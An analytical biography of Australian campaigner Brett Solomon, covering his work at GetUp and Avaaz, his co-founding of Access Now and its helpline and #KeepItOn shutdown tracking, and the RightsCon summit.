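# Brett Solomon: from GetUp and Avaaz to founding Access Now

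## Campaigning at GetUp and Avaaz, 2005 to 2009

Brett Solomon is an Australian human-rights campaigner who co-founded Access Now, a digital rights organisation, in 2009 and led it until 19 July 2024. Before that, he ran the Australian campaign group GetUp from 2005 to 2008, then worked as a campaign director at Avaaz, a similar global group, until 2009. He also started RightsCon, a summit on human rights and technology that first met in 2011. More recently, he has argued for "digital ceasefires", in which agreements to stop fighting also cover cyberattacks, internet shutdowns and other digital acts of war.

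Digital rights are human rights as they apply to digital technology. Solomon names privacy, expression, opinion, association and access to information as the five key ones. Much of the pressure for them comes from civil society, the organisations and activists that belong to neither government nor business. GetUp and Avaaz are civil society groups that campaign online. They recruit supporters by email and ask them to sign petitions, donate or turn out on one issue after another. Both call these supporters "members", but the term covers anyone on the email list, and members pay no dues and have no vote on who runs the organisation.

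Solomon has degrees in arts and law from the University of Sydney and a master's in international law from the University of New South Wales, according to Access Now's *Brett Solomon*. He worked for Amnesty International Australia and for Oxfam Australia, where he founded the International Youth Parliament. It brought together young activists, from 140 countries according to the expatriate network Advance, to compare plans for projects back home. *Getup, stand up*, a blog post by Barry (2007), traced Solomon's ideas about grassroots activism to his job at Oxfam. By 2010, a Sydney-based youth programme that appears to be the same scheme under a later name had helped participants develop more than 1,000 community projects, according to Oxfam Australia's *Australian initiative helps develop the next generation of humanitarian leaders*.

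### How GetUp worked

Jeremy Heimans and David Madden founded GetUp in 2005, and Solomon was its first executive director. The founders were young Australians who had studied at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and worked in the United States for MoveOn, an email-based group that began in 1998 with a one-sentence petition against impeaching President Bill Clinton. In the 2004 election, John Howard's conservative Coalition had won control of the Senate as well as the lower house, and Heimans and Madden adapted the MoveOn model for Australians who disliked the result. They stayed on the board while Solomon ran GetUp day to day. GetUp's national organiser, Oliver MacColl, said in FairSay's *Activism around an election* that the staff numbered around ten even in the election year.

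Ten people could run national campaigns because they could ask everyone on their email list to take part. The political scientist Vromen describes the general method in *Political Engagement in the Australian Digital Context*. Older advocacy groups rely on membership fees or regular donors. Newer groups keep a large email list that is free to join, write to it about whatever is urgent, and let people choose whether to sign a petition, write to a politician, come to a meeting or pay for an advertisement. Most of their money comes from small donations, each to a single appeal. A database records who responded to what, which helps staff decide whom to ask next time.

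In September 2007, GetUp made a spoof of the Howard government's television commercials about its climate policy. It put the spoof on its website and asked people to donate $200,000 to show it during the Australian Football League grand final, as the advertising blog Postkiwi reported. By the day before the match, donations had passed $200,000, and Stilgherrian pointed out in *Climate Clever-er* that ordinary people paying for an advertisement is news, so news programmes would show it for free. *Australia GetsUp! '07*, GetUp's report on the election, gives the final figure as over $250,000 in 72 hours, enough to keep the advertisement on air well after the match. Such publicity also brings new visitors to the website, and anyone who leaves an address is added to the list for the next appeal.

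GetUp's average online gift in 2007 was $47.51, so $250,000 amounts to about 5,300 gifts. The list held about 200,000 names at the time, so fewer than 3% of the people on it had to give. Over the whole year, 17,111 people gave online, or about one in thirteen of the year-end list.

A writer for the Australian news site Crikey complained that the spoof also mocked the thousands of people trying to save energy at home, and that GetUp was becoming smug.

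### The Hicks campaign

Before the election, GetUp's best-known cause was David Hicks, an Australian who had trained with al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and whom the United States held at Guantánamo Bay. GetUp focused its campaign on his right to a fair trial, which people could support without liking him. GetUp's *Annual Report 2006-2007* describes the campaign. A petition opened in late 2005 with 7,000 names and eventually reached about 65,000. Close to 20,000 members wrote to the US government about new legislation on detainees. Hicks's American military lawyer, Major Michael Mori, spoke at GetUp events and wrote on its blog. Polls that GetUp commissioned in December 2006 found that 71% of Australians, and 67% of Coalition voters, wanted Hicks home. When the foreign minister twice refused the petition, members gave more than $180,000 in 72 hours for billboards. On the day of the New South Wales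 state election in March 2007, volunteers in Howard's seat of Bennelong collected 10,143 postcards to the prime minister in ten hours.

Hicks pleaded guilty before a US military commission that month in exchange for his return to Australia, where he landed on 20 May 2007. Solomon thought the campaign was instrumental. The far-left critic Tiernan (2007), in *GetUp! Action for Australia*, accepted that the government had shifted as the public demanded action, but objected to calling the outcome a victory, arguing that Howard and the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, had struck a deal that put Hicks in an Adelaide prison under a gag order lasting through the election.

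These accounts are more compatible than they look, since a government hurt by the campaign would likely want Hicks off the front pages before polling day. It is still hard to say how much GetUp contributed, because smaller groups had worked on the case for years and GetUp's reports include no earlier poll to show whether opinion changed.

In August 2006, Howard dropped a bill to send asylum seekers who reached the mainland offshore for processing, because a Liberal senator had told him she would vote against it. GetUp's petition against the bill had reached 100,000 signatures that morning, the day of the Senate vote. At midday, half an hour before Howard dropped the bill, a skywriter spelled out "Vote No" above Parliament House. GetUp staff had spent days in Canberra lobbying undecided members of parliament, which may have helped, but the skywriting probably made no difference.

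### The 2007 election

Solomon announced GetUp's election programme to members in May 2007, and the Coalition lost office in November. By GetUp's own figures, it had 230,000 members by then and mobilised 8,000 volunteers, 3,500 of them at polling booths on election day. It also distributed over 150,000 personalised voting cards. Voters answered a survey on a GetUp website, which compared their answers with those of candidates who had completed the same survey and produced a card listing the closest matches. Only a handful of Liberal candidates replied, so few Liberals could appear on the cards.

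According to MacColl, GetUp put paid organisers in the areas it considered most important. Interns at the national office looked after other city areas, and rural volunteers mostly organised themselves with tools from the website. They handed out leaflets comparing the parties on GetUp's chosen issues.

GetUp's case that its campaigning changed the result rests on charts that compare "voter contacts" with winning margins. In Bennelong, where Howard lost his own seat, the projected margin was 1,659 votes, and GetUp counted 95,000 contacts before election day and 80,000 on the day. GetUp said the 10,143 Bennelong postcards came from one voter in eight, which implies that the seat had about 81,000 voters. It was therefore claiming more than two contacts per voter. These totals are weaker evidence than they first appear, because most of the contacts must have been leaflets handed to voters, and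 many people must have taken several.

The election report's counts are also inconsistent. The summary gives 8,000 volunteers and "over half a million" contacts, while the appendix gives 7,100 volunteers and 1.4 million contacts.

A contact did not necessarily change a vote. Of the five marginal seats in GetUp's chart, Labor won Bennelong, Eden-Monaro and Moreton, while the Liberals held Wentworth and Stirling, where GetUp had logged 110,000 and 75,000 contacts. The Liberal senator for the Australian Capital Territory, Gary Humphries, also kept his seat despite 220,000 contacts. The charts can't show whether the leafleting worked, because those margins might have been wider without it and GetUp's report has no comparable areas that the group left alone.

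Trade unions were also running a much bigger campaign, against Howard's workplace law, Work Choices. Since 2005 they had used television advertising, local organising and national days of protest. Muir (2010), in *'Your Rights at Work' campaign*, judges this the most significant campaign by any non-party group in Australian history and finds that it strongly influenced public opinion. GetUp had called its own campaign the "largest independent election campaign in Australian history". Any estimate of GetUp's effect on the election result has to account for the unions' campaign.

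Academic work on GetUp mostly examines its tactics and prominence. *Online movement mobilisation and electoral politics*, a peer-reviewed case study of the 2010 election, looks at GetUp's tactics and press coverage and concludes that it had become one of the most prominent civil society organisations in the campaign. In *Online campaigning organizations and storytelling strategies*, Vromen and Coleman examine how GetUp used stories to mobilise people. Vromen goes further in a 2017 book based on ten years of research, arguing that groups of this type have become leading advocates with real influence on government. These studies are decent evidence that politicians and journalists took GetUp seriously, but they don't show how many votes it moved in 2007.

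### Was GetUp a Labor front?

GetUp faced early accusations of party bias. Its founding board included Bill Shorten, a union leader, and Evan Thornley, both of whom later became Labor members of parliament. The former Liberal leader John Hewson also joined but quit within a month, citing lack of time. Solomon denied the charge in a July 2007 radio interview, saying that GetUp wanted a progressive Australia and so tended to attract progressive members. Heimans later made a similar argument to Dawkins and Mehlman in *Up and at them*, insisting that GetUp was not a front for any party.

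During the 2007 election campaign, little separated GetUp's work from party campaigning. The blog post *GetUp! Campaign* (2007) reproduces an October 2007 email in which GetUp promoted a television advertisement featuring Labor, Greens and Democrats politicians together, and urged Australians to vote to end the Coalition's "rubber stamp" in the Senate. Tiernan, writing from the left, called GetUp a prop for Labor that steered popular anger into a safe channel. In 2010 Solomon told The Monthly, an Australian magazine, that GetUp had seriously considered "turning the power of GetUp into a Labor campaigning machine". He recalled the group thinking that if electing Labor was the best way to help the country, "why the hell are we not just doing that", but GetUp decided against it. SBS News' *GetUp considered campaigning for Labor* (2010) reports that the magazine found little evidence of close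 links to Labor beyond coincidence, though unions had by then given more than $1 million to GetUp's 2010 election campaign.

The Australian Electoral Commission has considered three times whether GetUp is an "associated entity", which would require it to file financial returns. The legal test is narrow. A group qualifies if, among other things, a party controls it or it operates wholly or "to a significant extent" for a party's benefit. In 2005 the commission could not conclude that GetUp qualified. Its *GetUp Limited* (2010) reached the same view after Coalition senators complained, reasoning that indirect benefit doesn't count, that most GetUp campaigns concerned issues, and that a court would want proof beyond reasonable doubt. The commission acknowledged that many of GetUp's activities could be of some benefit to left-wing parties, and gave the 2007 Senate campaign in the capital as an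 example. Its second *GetUp Limited*, a later formal investigation covering the 2016 election, again found insufficient evidence.

GetUp was an independent group that spent an election year trying to take seats and Senate control away from one side. That makes "non-partisan", the word it used for itself in its 2007 election report, a poor fit. "Front" is also the wrong word, at least on the evidence anyone has produced.

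Crikey considered partisanship a lesser problem. In early 2009 it reported that GetUp had a $1 million wages bill and opaque accounts. It also complained of a "democratic deficit" because members supplied the money, and GetUp polled them every few months, but they had none of the control that union members have. This objection seems harder to answer than the one about partisanship, since it follows from what GetUp means by "member".

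### Leaving GetUp

Published membership figures for GetUp vary widely, mainly because each biography of Solomon uses the figure that was current when it was written. The list had barely 20,000 names when he started, 173,867 on 1 July 2007 and 230,000 at the election that November. It had nearly 300,000 when Solomon left in mid-2008, according to Hanney in *BrettUp! moves on*, and passed 343,000 in February 2010. The "over 430,000" in RightsCon's *Brett Solomon* and the 600,000 in Advance's 2013 biography must therefore describe GetUp well after he left.

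He told Hanney that he could now contribute more internationally than in Australia, and that organisations eventually need a new leader. He took a job in the New York office of Avaaz, which MoveOn and another advocacy group, Res Publica, had co-founded; Heimans had helped set it up. Avaaz had launched in January 2007 and had about 3.5 million members when Solomon joined, though it gave the same figure a year later, so the 2008 figure may be slightly high. Its campaign in support of the 2007 protests in Burma, probably its most famous early effort, had ended before he arrived.

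### At Avaaz

Little is recorded about what Solomon himself did at Avaaz. His biographies tend to call him "the" or simply "Campaign Director", but a staff list that Jarvik (2009) copied from the web shows several people with that title, including him. "Brett" is one of sixteen first names at the bottom of a July 2009 Avaaz email. The fullest source is NonProfit PRO's *Giving Voice*. In it Solomon, who had left by then, explains how Avaaz built its September 2009 climate campaign, but it isn't clear which parts were his. Another campaign director, Ben Wikler, ran Avaaz's climate work, according to the Berkman Center's *Changing the World of Changing the World*.

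Still, his explanation describes the method well at global scale. Avaaz normally chose its campaigns by polling a sample of about 10,000 members. This time it wanted to replace its usual short campaigns with a months-long one leading up to the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen that December. In late August it emailed the entire list and asked members to vote yes or no. People who clicked yes landed on a page with a petition and a form for telling friends. More than 100,000 voted, and 96% said yes.

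Avaaz announced the result in a second email and asked for $150,000 by 7 September. Members gave $158,000 in five days. In the third email, Avaaz asked people to host an event on 21 September, and in the fourth it asked everyone else to attend one. On the day, crowds gathered at more than 2,600 events in 135 countries, held up their phones and rang their leaders. Avaaz reported back with video in a fifth email and announced the next date.

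Solomon admitted that a small sample would probably have given the same answer. He wanted the whole list to vote because he believed people are much more likely to act after they have had a say. He also said Avaaz would have dropped the plan if only 30% had voted yes. That makes the vote a real one, though Avaaz wrote the question and the 100,000 people who answered were around 3% of its membership.

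The Copenhagen conference failed to produce the treaty Avaaz wanted. According to The World Today's *Key web-based campaigns* (2012), the failure left some scepticism about relying on electronic activism alone. Solomon had already moved on to Access, later called Access Now, which grew out of the Iranian protests of 2009.

### Do online petitions achieve anything?

GetUp's style of activism had drawn criticism since its launch. Norton (2007), in *GetUp!'s entrepreneurial success*, repeated his 2005 judgement that its supporters' politics seemed to be as much about showing what kind of people they were as about making a difference. Arvanitakis (2011), in *GetUp!*, was more sympathetic to the cause but argued that progressive movements need members who will do more than tick a box. In 2012 the writer Jillian York dismissed most of Avaaz's work as "clicktivism". York was more worried about the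 exceptions, chiefly the satellite phones Avaaz had sent into Syria after Solomon left. According to accounts York had gathered, Avaaz sent them without training people in the risks.

The Economist's *A town crier in the global village* put Avaaz's total at over 23 million "actions", but that figure doesn't refute the critics, because it counts sending a message to a politician the same as helping to pay for Burmese monks' satellite phones.

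The best numbers come from Vromen, whose team studied more than 17,000 Australian petitions on the website Change.org. Only 5% were labelled a "victory", or 10% excluding those still open, and three-quarters of the signatories had only ever signed one. This low success rate can't be applied to GetUp, because anyone can start a Change.org petition about anything, and over a quarter of these concerned consumer complaints or other non-political matters. GetUp and Avaaz picked a few targets and put staff, money and a large list behind each, though they still failed fairly often. The World Today's short list of campaigns includes some that succeeded, such as the one against Uganda's anti-gay bill, which parliament dropped in 2010 after 450,000 people signed Avaaz's petition. The bill came back the following year, without the death penalty.

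The better defence is that a signature was only meant as a first step. It showed the organisers who cared about a subject, so they could then ask those people for something harder. Solomon's five emails of 2009 followed this approach, asking first for a click, then for a donation, and finally for an hour in a public square. GetUp's 2007 figures give a rough idea of how many people did more than sign, with 7,000 or 8,000 volunteers from a list of 230,000, a little over 3%. Critics can fairly point out that the other 97% did not volunteer, but most of the volunteers would have been hard to find without the list, which was free to join.

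## Founding and building Access Now, 2009 to 2024

Access Now grew out of a volunteer effort to keep Iranians online. After Iran's presidential election on 12 June 2009, the authorities declared the incumbent, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the winner. Supporters of the reformist candidate, Mir Hossein Mousavi, thought the result was fraudulent and protested for weeks in the major cities, in what became known as the Green Movement. They posted videos of the protests online, and the government blocked websites and slowed connections.

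Cameran Ashraf, an Iranian-American working in information technology, was among the people abroad who tried to help. He describes the work in the Atlantic Council's *Iranians sacrificed their lives to share videos of regime violence*. He started by learning to set up proxy servers, which let people reach blocked sites.

Normally, someone in Tehran who wants to read a foreign news site sends a request through an Iranian internet provider, which drops the request if the site's address is on a list of banned ones. With a proxy, the reader's computer instead contacts a machine abroad whose address isn't on the list. That machine fetches the page and sends it back. The provider sees only a connection to an unfamiliar computer, and if the connection is encrypted, it can't tell which page the reader asked for. This works until the censors find the proxy's address and ban that too, so volunteers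 have to keep supplying new ones. A proxy doesn't work if the government cuts the connection completely.

The volunteers worked eighteen-hour shifts, and by Ashraf's count tens of thousands of Iranians used the servers every day. The group also defended websites that the government was trying to knock offline, and gave journalists and activists tools to protect themselves. Ashraf's favourite project was saving videos of the protests, which the authorities were trying to erase. Some activists were also deleting their own footage because they feared persecution. Ashraf downloaded thousands of clips. The group converted them to formats that mobile phones could play and sent them back into Iran, where more than three million people downloaded them.

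Ashraf wrote this about fifteen years later, and the figures are his own. The largest, five million Iranians a day, or more than a quarter of the country's internet users, is the audience of the websites the group defended. It doesn't measure how many people would have lost those sites without the volunteers. The reported number of people who received security tools varies from "hundreds" in this account to "thousands" in his biography at Global Voices, a network of bloggers and journalists.

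### Who founded it?

Some accounts name two founders of Access Now and others name four. The Berkman Center's *#iranelection*, the notice for a talk at Harvard on 24 November 2009, explains the difference by naming the two speakers, Solomon and Ashraf, as founders together with "two others" who would be in the room. EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2016), a profile that Access Now wrote for a European network of digital rights groups, names all four: Solomon, Ashraf, Sina Rabbani and Kim Pham.

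Ashraf seems to have led the technical response. The Harvard notice says he helped coordinate a network of technologists and activists, while the Global Voices biography says he assembled the team. The Harvard notice lists only campaigning jobs for Solomon, who was apparently still at Avaaz in July 2009, a month after the protests began. His main contribution was probably turning an emergency effort into a permanent organisation, which he then ran for fifteen years. None of these accounts distinguishes Rabbani's and Pham's work from the group's.

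Solomon's old contacts helped fund Access Now. The earliest grant in *Funding*, the organization's public list of its income, is $50,000 from MoveOn in February 2010, and Avaaz gave $16,800 that June. Together they supplied about 15% of the roughly $450,000 listed for 2010.

### Combining four kinds of work

Solomon wanted an organisation that could help people use proxies to get round online blocks and also work on the laws and company decisions behind those blocks. In his Access Now resignation post, *Stepping down so others can step up*, he recalled knowing "intuitively" that a global group combining technical, policy and advocacy expertise could make a difference.

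Access Now's funding list gives a rough idea of when each part of its work began. In November 2010 a foundation paid $75,000 for proxies and other ways around censorship, and a month later another gave $20,000 for policy papers and campaign tools. Sida, the Swedish government's development agency, paid $781,000 for digital security in July 2013, the month before Access Now's Digital Security Helpline logged its first case. The list first includes "grants" as a purpose of Sida's funding in July 2015.

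Since then, Access Now has given more than $9.7 million to at least 180 groups in 66 countries, Solomon (2024) wrote in *A pathway forward for digital rights*, a memo from when he left. That averages at most about $54,000 per group. He wanted other funders to move faster too, telling them to "stop writing strategies and prioritize releasing funds!"

Like GetUp and Avaaz, Access Now campaigned with online petitions and email alerts. In its 2016 profile, it claimed a part in victories for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, in the European Union, the United States and India. It also listed a win against data retention in Paraguay. It said that none of its successes in the EU would have been possible without EDRi, which makes it hard to say how much Access Now itself contributed.

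GetUp got most of its money from small donations by people on its email list, but Access Now's individual supporters gave only $22,541 in 2011 and $35,166 in 2012. Access Now therefore needed money from governments, foundations and companies, and critics later made this their main argument against it.

### A helpline request, from email to takedown

Access Now had helped activists informally for four years before it set up the helpline in 2013, with a first team in Tunisia. Teams in Costa Rica and the Philippines followed, and the service has run around the clock since May 2014. *10,000 cases* (Bedoya, Carbone and Cheng, 2021) describes the helpline's first seven years and its 10,000th request, which came from a women's rights group in Costa Rica.

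An attacker made a Facebook page that looked like one of Facebook's own, then tagged the group in a post claiming that someone had reported it. The attacker told the group to confirm its account by logging in through a link, which led to a fake login page outside Facebook. The group sent the post and the link to the helpline without clicking.

Under the helpline's procedures, each new email opens a numbered ticket. Staff in Manila, Tunis and San José take eight-hour shifts so someone is always on duty. If nobody has answered after 60 minutes, the shift leaders get an alert, and after 90 minutes the helpline's director gets one too. The client should have a reply within two hours, according to Access Now's *Acknowledging report*, a page of the helpline's operating manual.

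Staff then check whether the person asking is eligible for help. Access Now's *Helpline Terms of Service* (2025) exclude anyone under 18, current holders of political office, criminal and military groups, and people outside civil society. Staff can also refuse a request that would put them or their partners in too much danger. A referral from a group that Access Now trusts speeds up this check, and partner organisations referred 41% of the cases in 2020. The person handling the case also sets its priority based on how urgent and serious the problem is, given the client's country and type of work.

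Staff follow written instructions for common problems, and by 2021 they had more than 150 articles and 120 email templates. In the Costa Rican case, the helpline and the women's group got the Facebook page and the fake login site taken down. While they waited, staff warned other civil society help desks and reported the link to Google Safe Browsing and Netcraft, two services that help browsers and antivirus programs recognise malicious sites.

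The two-hour promise applies only to the first reply. Cases took four and a half weeks on average. Emergencies took around four weeks, and preventive work, such as reviewing an organisation's security, took around six. Part of the delay is outside the helpline's control. The most common emergency is a lost or stolen account (487 requests in 2020), and recovering one usually depends on the company that runs the platform. Bedoya and colleagues call their experience with these companies "decidedly mixed" and note that some offer no support.

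Requests to Access Now's helpline appear to have grown about fivefold between 2013 and 2020. Bedoya and colleagues report growth of 1,288.8%, from 152 requests a year to 2,111 in 2020, but the 152 appears to be the total for 2013, when the helpline logged cases only from 23 August. At that pace, a full year would have brought about 420. Access Now's *Digital Security Helpline* (2024) puts the total for 2023 at 3,709 requests. Emergencies made up 82% of cases that year, compared with two-thirds from 2013 to 2020.

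### Counting internet shutdowns

The helpline's busiest day up to 2021 was 4 June 2019, when it received 24 cases about Sudan during a violent crackdown on protesters and a network shutdown. Digital security advice is of limited use to people who can't get online. Access Now has fought shutdowns mainly through #KeepItOn, a coalition it has coordinated since 2016. Khan and Anthonio (2026) reported in *#KeepItOn* that the coalition had more than 370 organisations from 106 countries by August 2026. They were publicising an open letter urging Zambia to keep the internet on during its election.

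Access Now defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes the internet or electronic communications unusable for a population or place, often to control information. The disruption must last more than an hour. The definition covers blocking a social network, cutting off a whole country, and slowing a country's connections until they are useless.

The hard part of applying this definition is telling whether a disruption was intentional, because governments sometimes blame shutdowns on technical faults and real faults can look like shutdowns. Access Now uses reports from volunteers and automated network measurements to identify possible shutdowns. Staff then look for confirmation from people in the country, internet companies or the news media before adding a shutdown to the count.

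*Comparing Measures of Internet Censorship* (Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler, 2020) checked the results against two sets of expert ratings. Freedom House, an American democracy group, has one trained expert or organisation assess each country. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, combines the answers of several experts. For every country and year from 2016 to 2019 that all three sources covered, the paper compared whether each recorded a government shutdown of the internet and whether each recorded a government block on social media. All three agreed on shutdowns 65.4% of the time and on social media blocks 56.5% of the time. The table shows how often each source disagreed with the other two.

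| Source | Only one to report a shutdown | Only one to report no shutdown | Only one to report a social media block | Only one to report no social media block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now | 1.15% | 8.1% | 0.8% | 18.1% |
| Freedom House | 2.3% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 1.15% |
| V-Dem | 19.6% | 1.9% | 14.6% | 1.5% |

Access Now rarely reported censorship that the other two sources didn't, which suggests it had few false positives. It was much more likely than the experts to miss censorship that both other sources had found. Most of these gaps were in North Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler think this is probably because journalists and volunteers there are less able to confirm what has happened. V-Dem reported many cases that the others didn't. Some of these seem to be real censorship that the others missed, and some seem to be mistakes, such as treating a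 social media block in Venezuela as a full shutdown.

The comparison measures the sources only against each other, since nobody has a perfect list, and the experts may have read Access Now's reports before giving their ratings. It also covers only whether a country had any shutdown in a given year, so it can't confirm the number of separate shutdowns, which Solomon's memo gives as at least 1,500 since 2016. Given how Access Now confirms cases, the true figure is probably higher, and the undercount is probably worst in some of the most repressive countries.

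### Who paid for it?

Access Now grew quickly, according to its tax filings. It spent $438,000 in 2010, according to a copy of ProPublica's database of non-profit filings at Longterm Wiki. In 2021 its revenue was $14.4 million and its expenses were $10.2 million. Revenue rose to about $15 million in 2022. In 2024, the year Solomon left, it took in $16.2 million and spent $15.1 million, as Longterm Wiki's *Access Now — annual-revenue* records. Access Now passed some of this money on to smaller groups, so these totals overstate what it had for its own work.

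From 2010 to 2021, government development agencies provided 53% of Access Now's funding, foundations 27%, companies 17% and individuals just over 2%, according to the organisation's *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*. NGO Monitor, an Israeli group that tracks the funding of advocacy organisations, lists seven governments among the donors, including Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

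InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, points out in its profile of Access Now that the group takes money from companies whose data collection it criticises, such as Facebook and Google. Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave its helpline $500,000 in February 2023 alone.

Access Now's policy is to refuse any money that would endanger its staff or the people it helps, damage its relationships with them, compromise its independence or harm its reputation. It admits that large sums can be hard to turn down. It tells funders before they pay that they can't influence its positions, and it accepts no money from the US government because doing so could put the people it supports at risk.

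A written policy proves little by itself, but there is some evidence that the companies' funding did not silence Access Now. Bedoya and colleagues thank Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter for funding the helpline, but in the same report they describe a "human rights crisis" on technology companies' platforms and call the help from many companies' safety teams "not enough". The report can't show whether staff held back other criticism.

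Government money seems the more important issue, since there was three times as much of it. Much of it was earmarked for particular subjects. In 2023 the German foreign ministry made separate grants for work on Ukraine, Iran and Myanmar. A grant for work on Iran needn't affect what Access Now says about the country, but it probably affects how much time staff can spend on it compared with a country that no donor has picked. The policy rules out changing priorities to suit funders "unless their interests overlap with ours", which is a fairly broad exception.

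Solomon thanked governments and companies in his resignation post. He conceded that these partnerships "haven't always been easy" but called them essential to the organisation's development. He didn't say which had been difficult or why.

### Outputs and outcomes

When Solomon announced his departure, Access Now had about 135 staff, and the helpline had worked on almost 20,000 tickets since 2013. His memo gives a good reason not to read too much into such numbers, because it distinguishes outputs, such as a "beautiful report", from outcomes, such as a decision-maker changing their mind after reading it. Digital security support is likewise an output, and the outcome is that the person who receives it is safer. He argues that the hard work is turning outputs into outcomes.

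By this standard, the tickets, the grants and the list of 1,500 shutdowns are all outputs. The list shows that Access Now was keeping watch, but also that governments kept shutting down the internet. Solomon bluntly asked why activists still draft joint letters when they have heard that most companies throw them away, and said he couldn't count how often he had chosen the wrong tactics himself. #KeepItOn still relies on open letters, though it addresses many of them to governments, which may read them more carefully.

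The shutdown data may have had more influence than the letters. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, has used the data in the scorecards that help it decide which countries receive money, so a government that cuts off the internet risks a worse score. However, this doesn't establish that any government kept its network running as a result.

The Costa Rican case is small, but its effect is easier to see. The helpline and the women's group acted against a fake Facebook page and a fake login site, and both came down. The group had already spotted the trap, so the removal mainly helped other people who might have fallen for it. Access Now is the only source for the story, and Facebook might have removed the page eventually anyway. Still, it is reasonable to give the helpline some of the credit, because so few steps separate its work from the result. The same can't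 be assumed of the other 9,999 cases, because a closed ticket can mean either that a client recovered an account or that nothing more could be done.

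## RightsCon, the summit Solomon started

Much of Access Now's work depends on what companies and governments decide, so it runs RightsCon to bring activists together with people who work for both. Solomon opened the first one, then called the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference, in San Francisco on 25 October 2011. Chapman (2011) reported in *Internet role in human rights gets spotlight* that the sponsors included Google, Facebook, Skype, Mozilla and Yahoo. Solomon told the audience that Silicon Valley had become "a digital beacon of hope". Bob Boorstin, Google's public policy director, blamed governments, saying "we're here because of the actions of governments."

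Alaa Abd El Fattah, an Egyptian blogger facing a military tribunal, was also highly critical of companies. That January, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government had ordered phone and internet companies to cut off service. According to an account of his speech in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human Rights and the internet*, he argued that Vodafone and the other providers knew a law allowed such orders but didn't fight it when the government proposed it. He said that when the order came, they complied promptly and argued that they had no choice. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference* (2011) quotes his advice for next time: "go to court, ask for due process".

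A lawsuit might well have failed in Mubarak's Egypt. His point about timing is stronger, because a company can object more freely to a proposed law than it can when soldiers are in the streets.

Abd El Fattah flew straight from the conference back to Egypt, where he was detained, according to Access Now's *Statement from detained Egyptian blogger Alaa Abd El Fattah* (2014). He spent most of the following years in prison. EFF, an American digital rights group, reported that the opening ceremony of RightsCon in Taipei in February 2025 included a call for his release.

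### Who comes, and who pays

Access Now builds the RightsCon programme from an open call for proposals. Outside advisers assess the proposals, and Access Now staff put the schedule together. The formats in Access Now's *RightsCon program* include workshops, which teach skills, and roundtables, where people get comments on a draft policy or project. Some sessions are private. One past participant, quoted on Access Now's page for sponsors, thought the application form itself led to new collaborations because it asks what each session is meant to achieve and what will follow it.

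Most people who attend RightsCon are activists. Access Now (2025) counted 5,689 participants in Taipei, of whom 56% came from civil society, 11% from universities, 7.4% from companies (about 420 people) and 4.9% from governments (about 280). Solomon wanted company employees and officials there for tactical reasons. In his 2024 memo, he wrote that campaigns are most likely to win with civil society, "champions within government, and a company or two on our side". The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives another reason in *RightsCon Was Canceled, But There Was Still A Lot To Learn*, which calls RightsCon one of the few remaining conferences where technology leaders have to face the communities their systems affect.

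Foundations, governments, companies and ticket buyers pay for the summit, and anything left over goes to Access Now's general expenses. About 90% of participants pay nothing for their tickets. Access Now's *RightsCon Funding Policy* rules out guaranteed speaking slots for sponsors, but its *RightsCon 2026 Sponsor Pack* (2025) offers them booths, introductions to other participants and, at the higher levels, private meeting rooms. This makes it easier for companies to meet people who criticise them.

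By 2025, RightsCon also risked losing the companies that attended. In Taipei, activists attacked technology leaders for siding with the Trump administration, and some of the criticism was sweeping enough to put off the whole private sector, according to *A Dispatch from RightsCon* by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Access Now acknowledged "tensions within the model" and promised to consult people about it.

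### Twelve summits under Solomon

RightsCon's first five summits alternated between San Francisco (2011, 2014 and 2016) and cities in other regions (Rio de Janeiro in 2012 and Manila in 2015). The summit then moved to Brussels in 2017, Toronto in 2018 and Tunis in 2019. The pandemic moved it online from 2020 to 2022, and San José, Costa Rica, hosted the twelfth summit, the last of Solomon's time, in June 2023.

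The table gives attendance where figures exist. The San Francisco count comes from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Where Open Net and Human Rights Met* (2014), and the Manila count from HRonlinePH (2025), a Philippine human rights site. The others come from Access Now, but the Tunis and San José totals are estimates, calculated from the percentage changes that Access Now (2021) and its Taipei report gave for the next summits.

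| Summit | In person | Online | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2014 | over 700 | – | 50 |
| Manila, 2015 | over 600 | – | 40 |
| Tunis, 2019 | about 2,800 | – | – |
| Online, 2020 | – | 7,681 | 157 |
| San José, 2023 | about 2,900 | about 5,400 | 169 |
| Taipei, 2025 | 3,249 | 2,440 | 154 |

Moving the summit around the world makes it easier for some people to reach, but the host government still decides who gets in. Access Now admits that few Africans made it to San José in person, "largely due to visa-related challenges". It doesn't say how many people were refused visas, and the challenges could also include delays and costs. Abd El Fattah had already raised the problem in *You Have Not Yet Been Defeated*, his 2017 letter to RightsCon from prison, where he wondered whether the organisers would ever find a venue "in a country that gives visas to people like me".

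After San José, Access Now put more work into visas. For Taipei, it issued 746 invitation letters and helped 362 people apply for electronic visas through an arrangement with Taiwan's digital ministry. It also spent $216,656 to help 126 people attend, about $1,700 each. Even so, Africans made up only about 9% of participants, including those online.

### What came out of the meetings

Some of RightsCon's results came directly from problems that speakers described. At the first summit, the Thai journalist Chiranuch Premchaiporn faced up to 20 years in prison because she hadn't deleted readers' comments about the monarchy quickly enough. In Manila four years later, civil society groups launched the Manila Principles, guidelines on when the law should hold a website or internet provider responsible for what its users post. The #KeepItOn coalition formed at the 2016 summit, where participants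 also agreed on a definition of an internet shutdown.

At the 2018 summit, Access Now and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration, on the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. Machine learning systems find patterns in past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. If a company trains one on old hiring decisions in which managers turned down women more often than equally good men, the system is likely to do the same. Removing each applicant's sex from the data may not help, since other details on a CV can hint at it.

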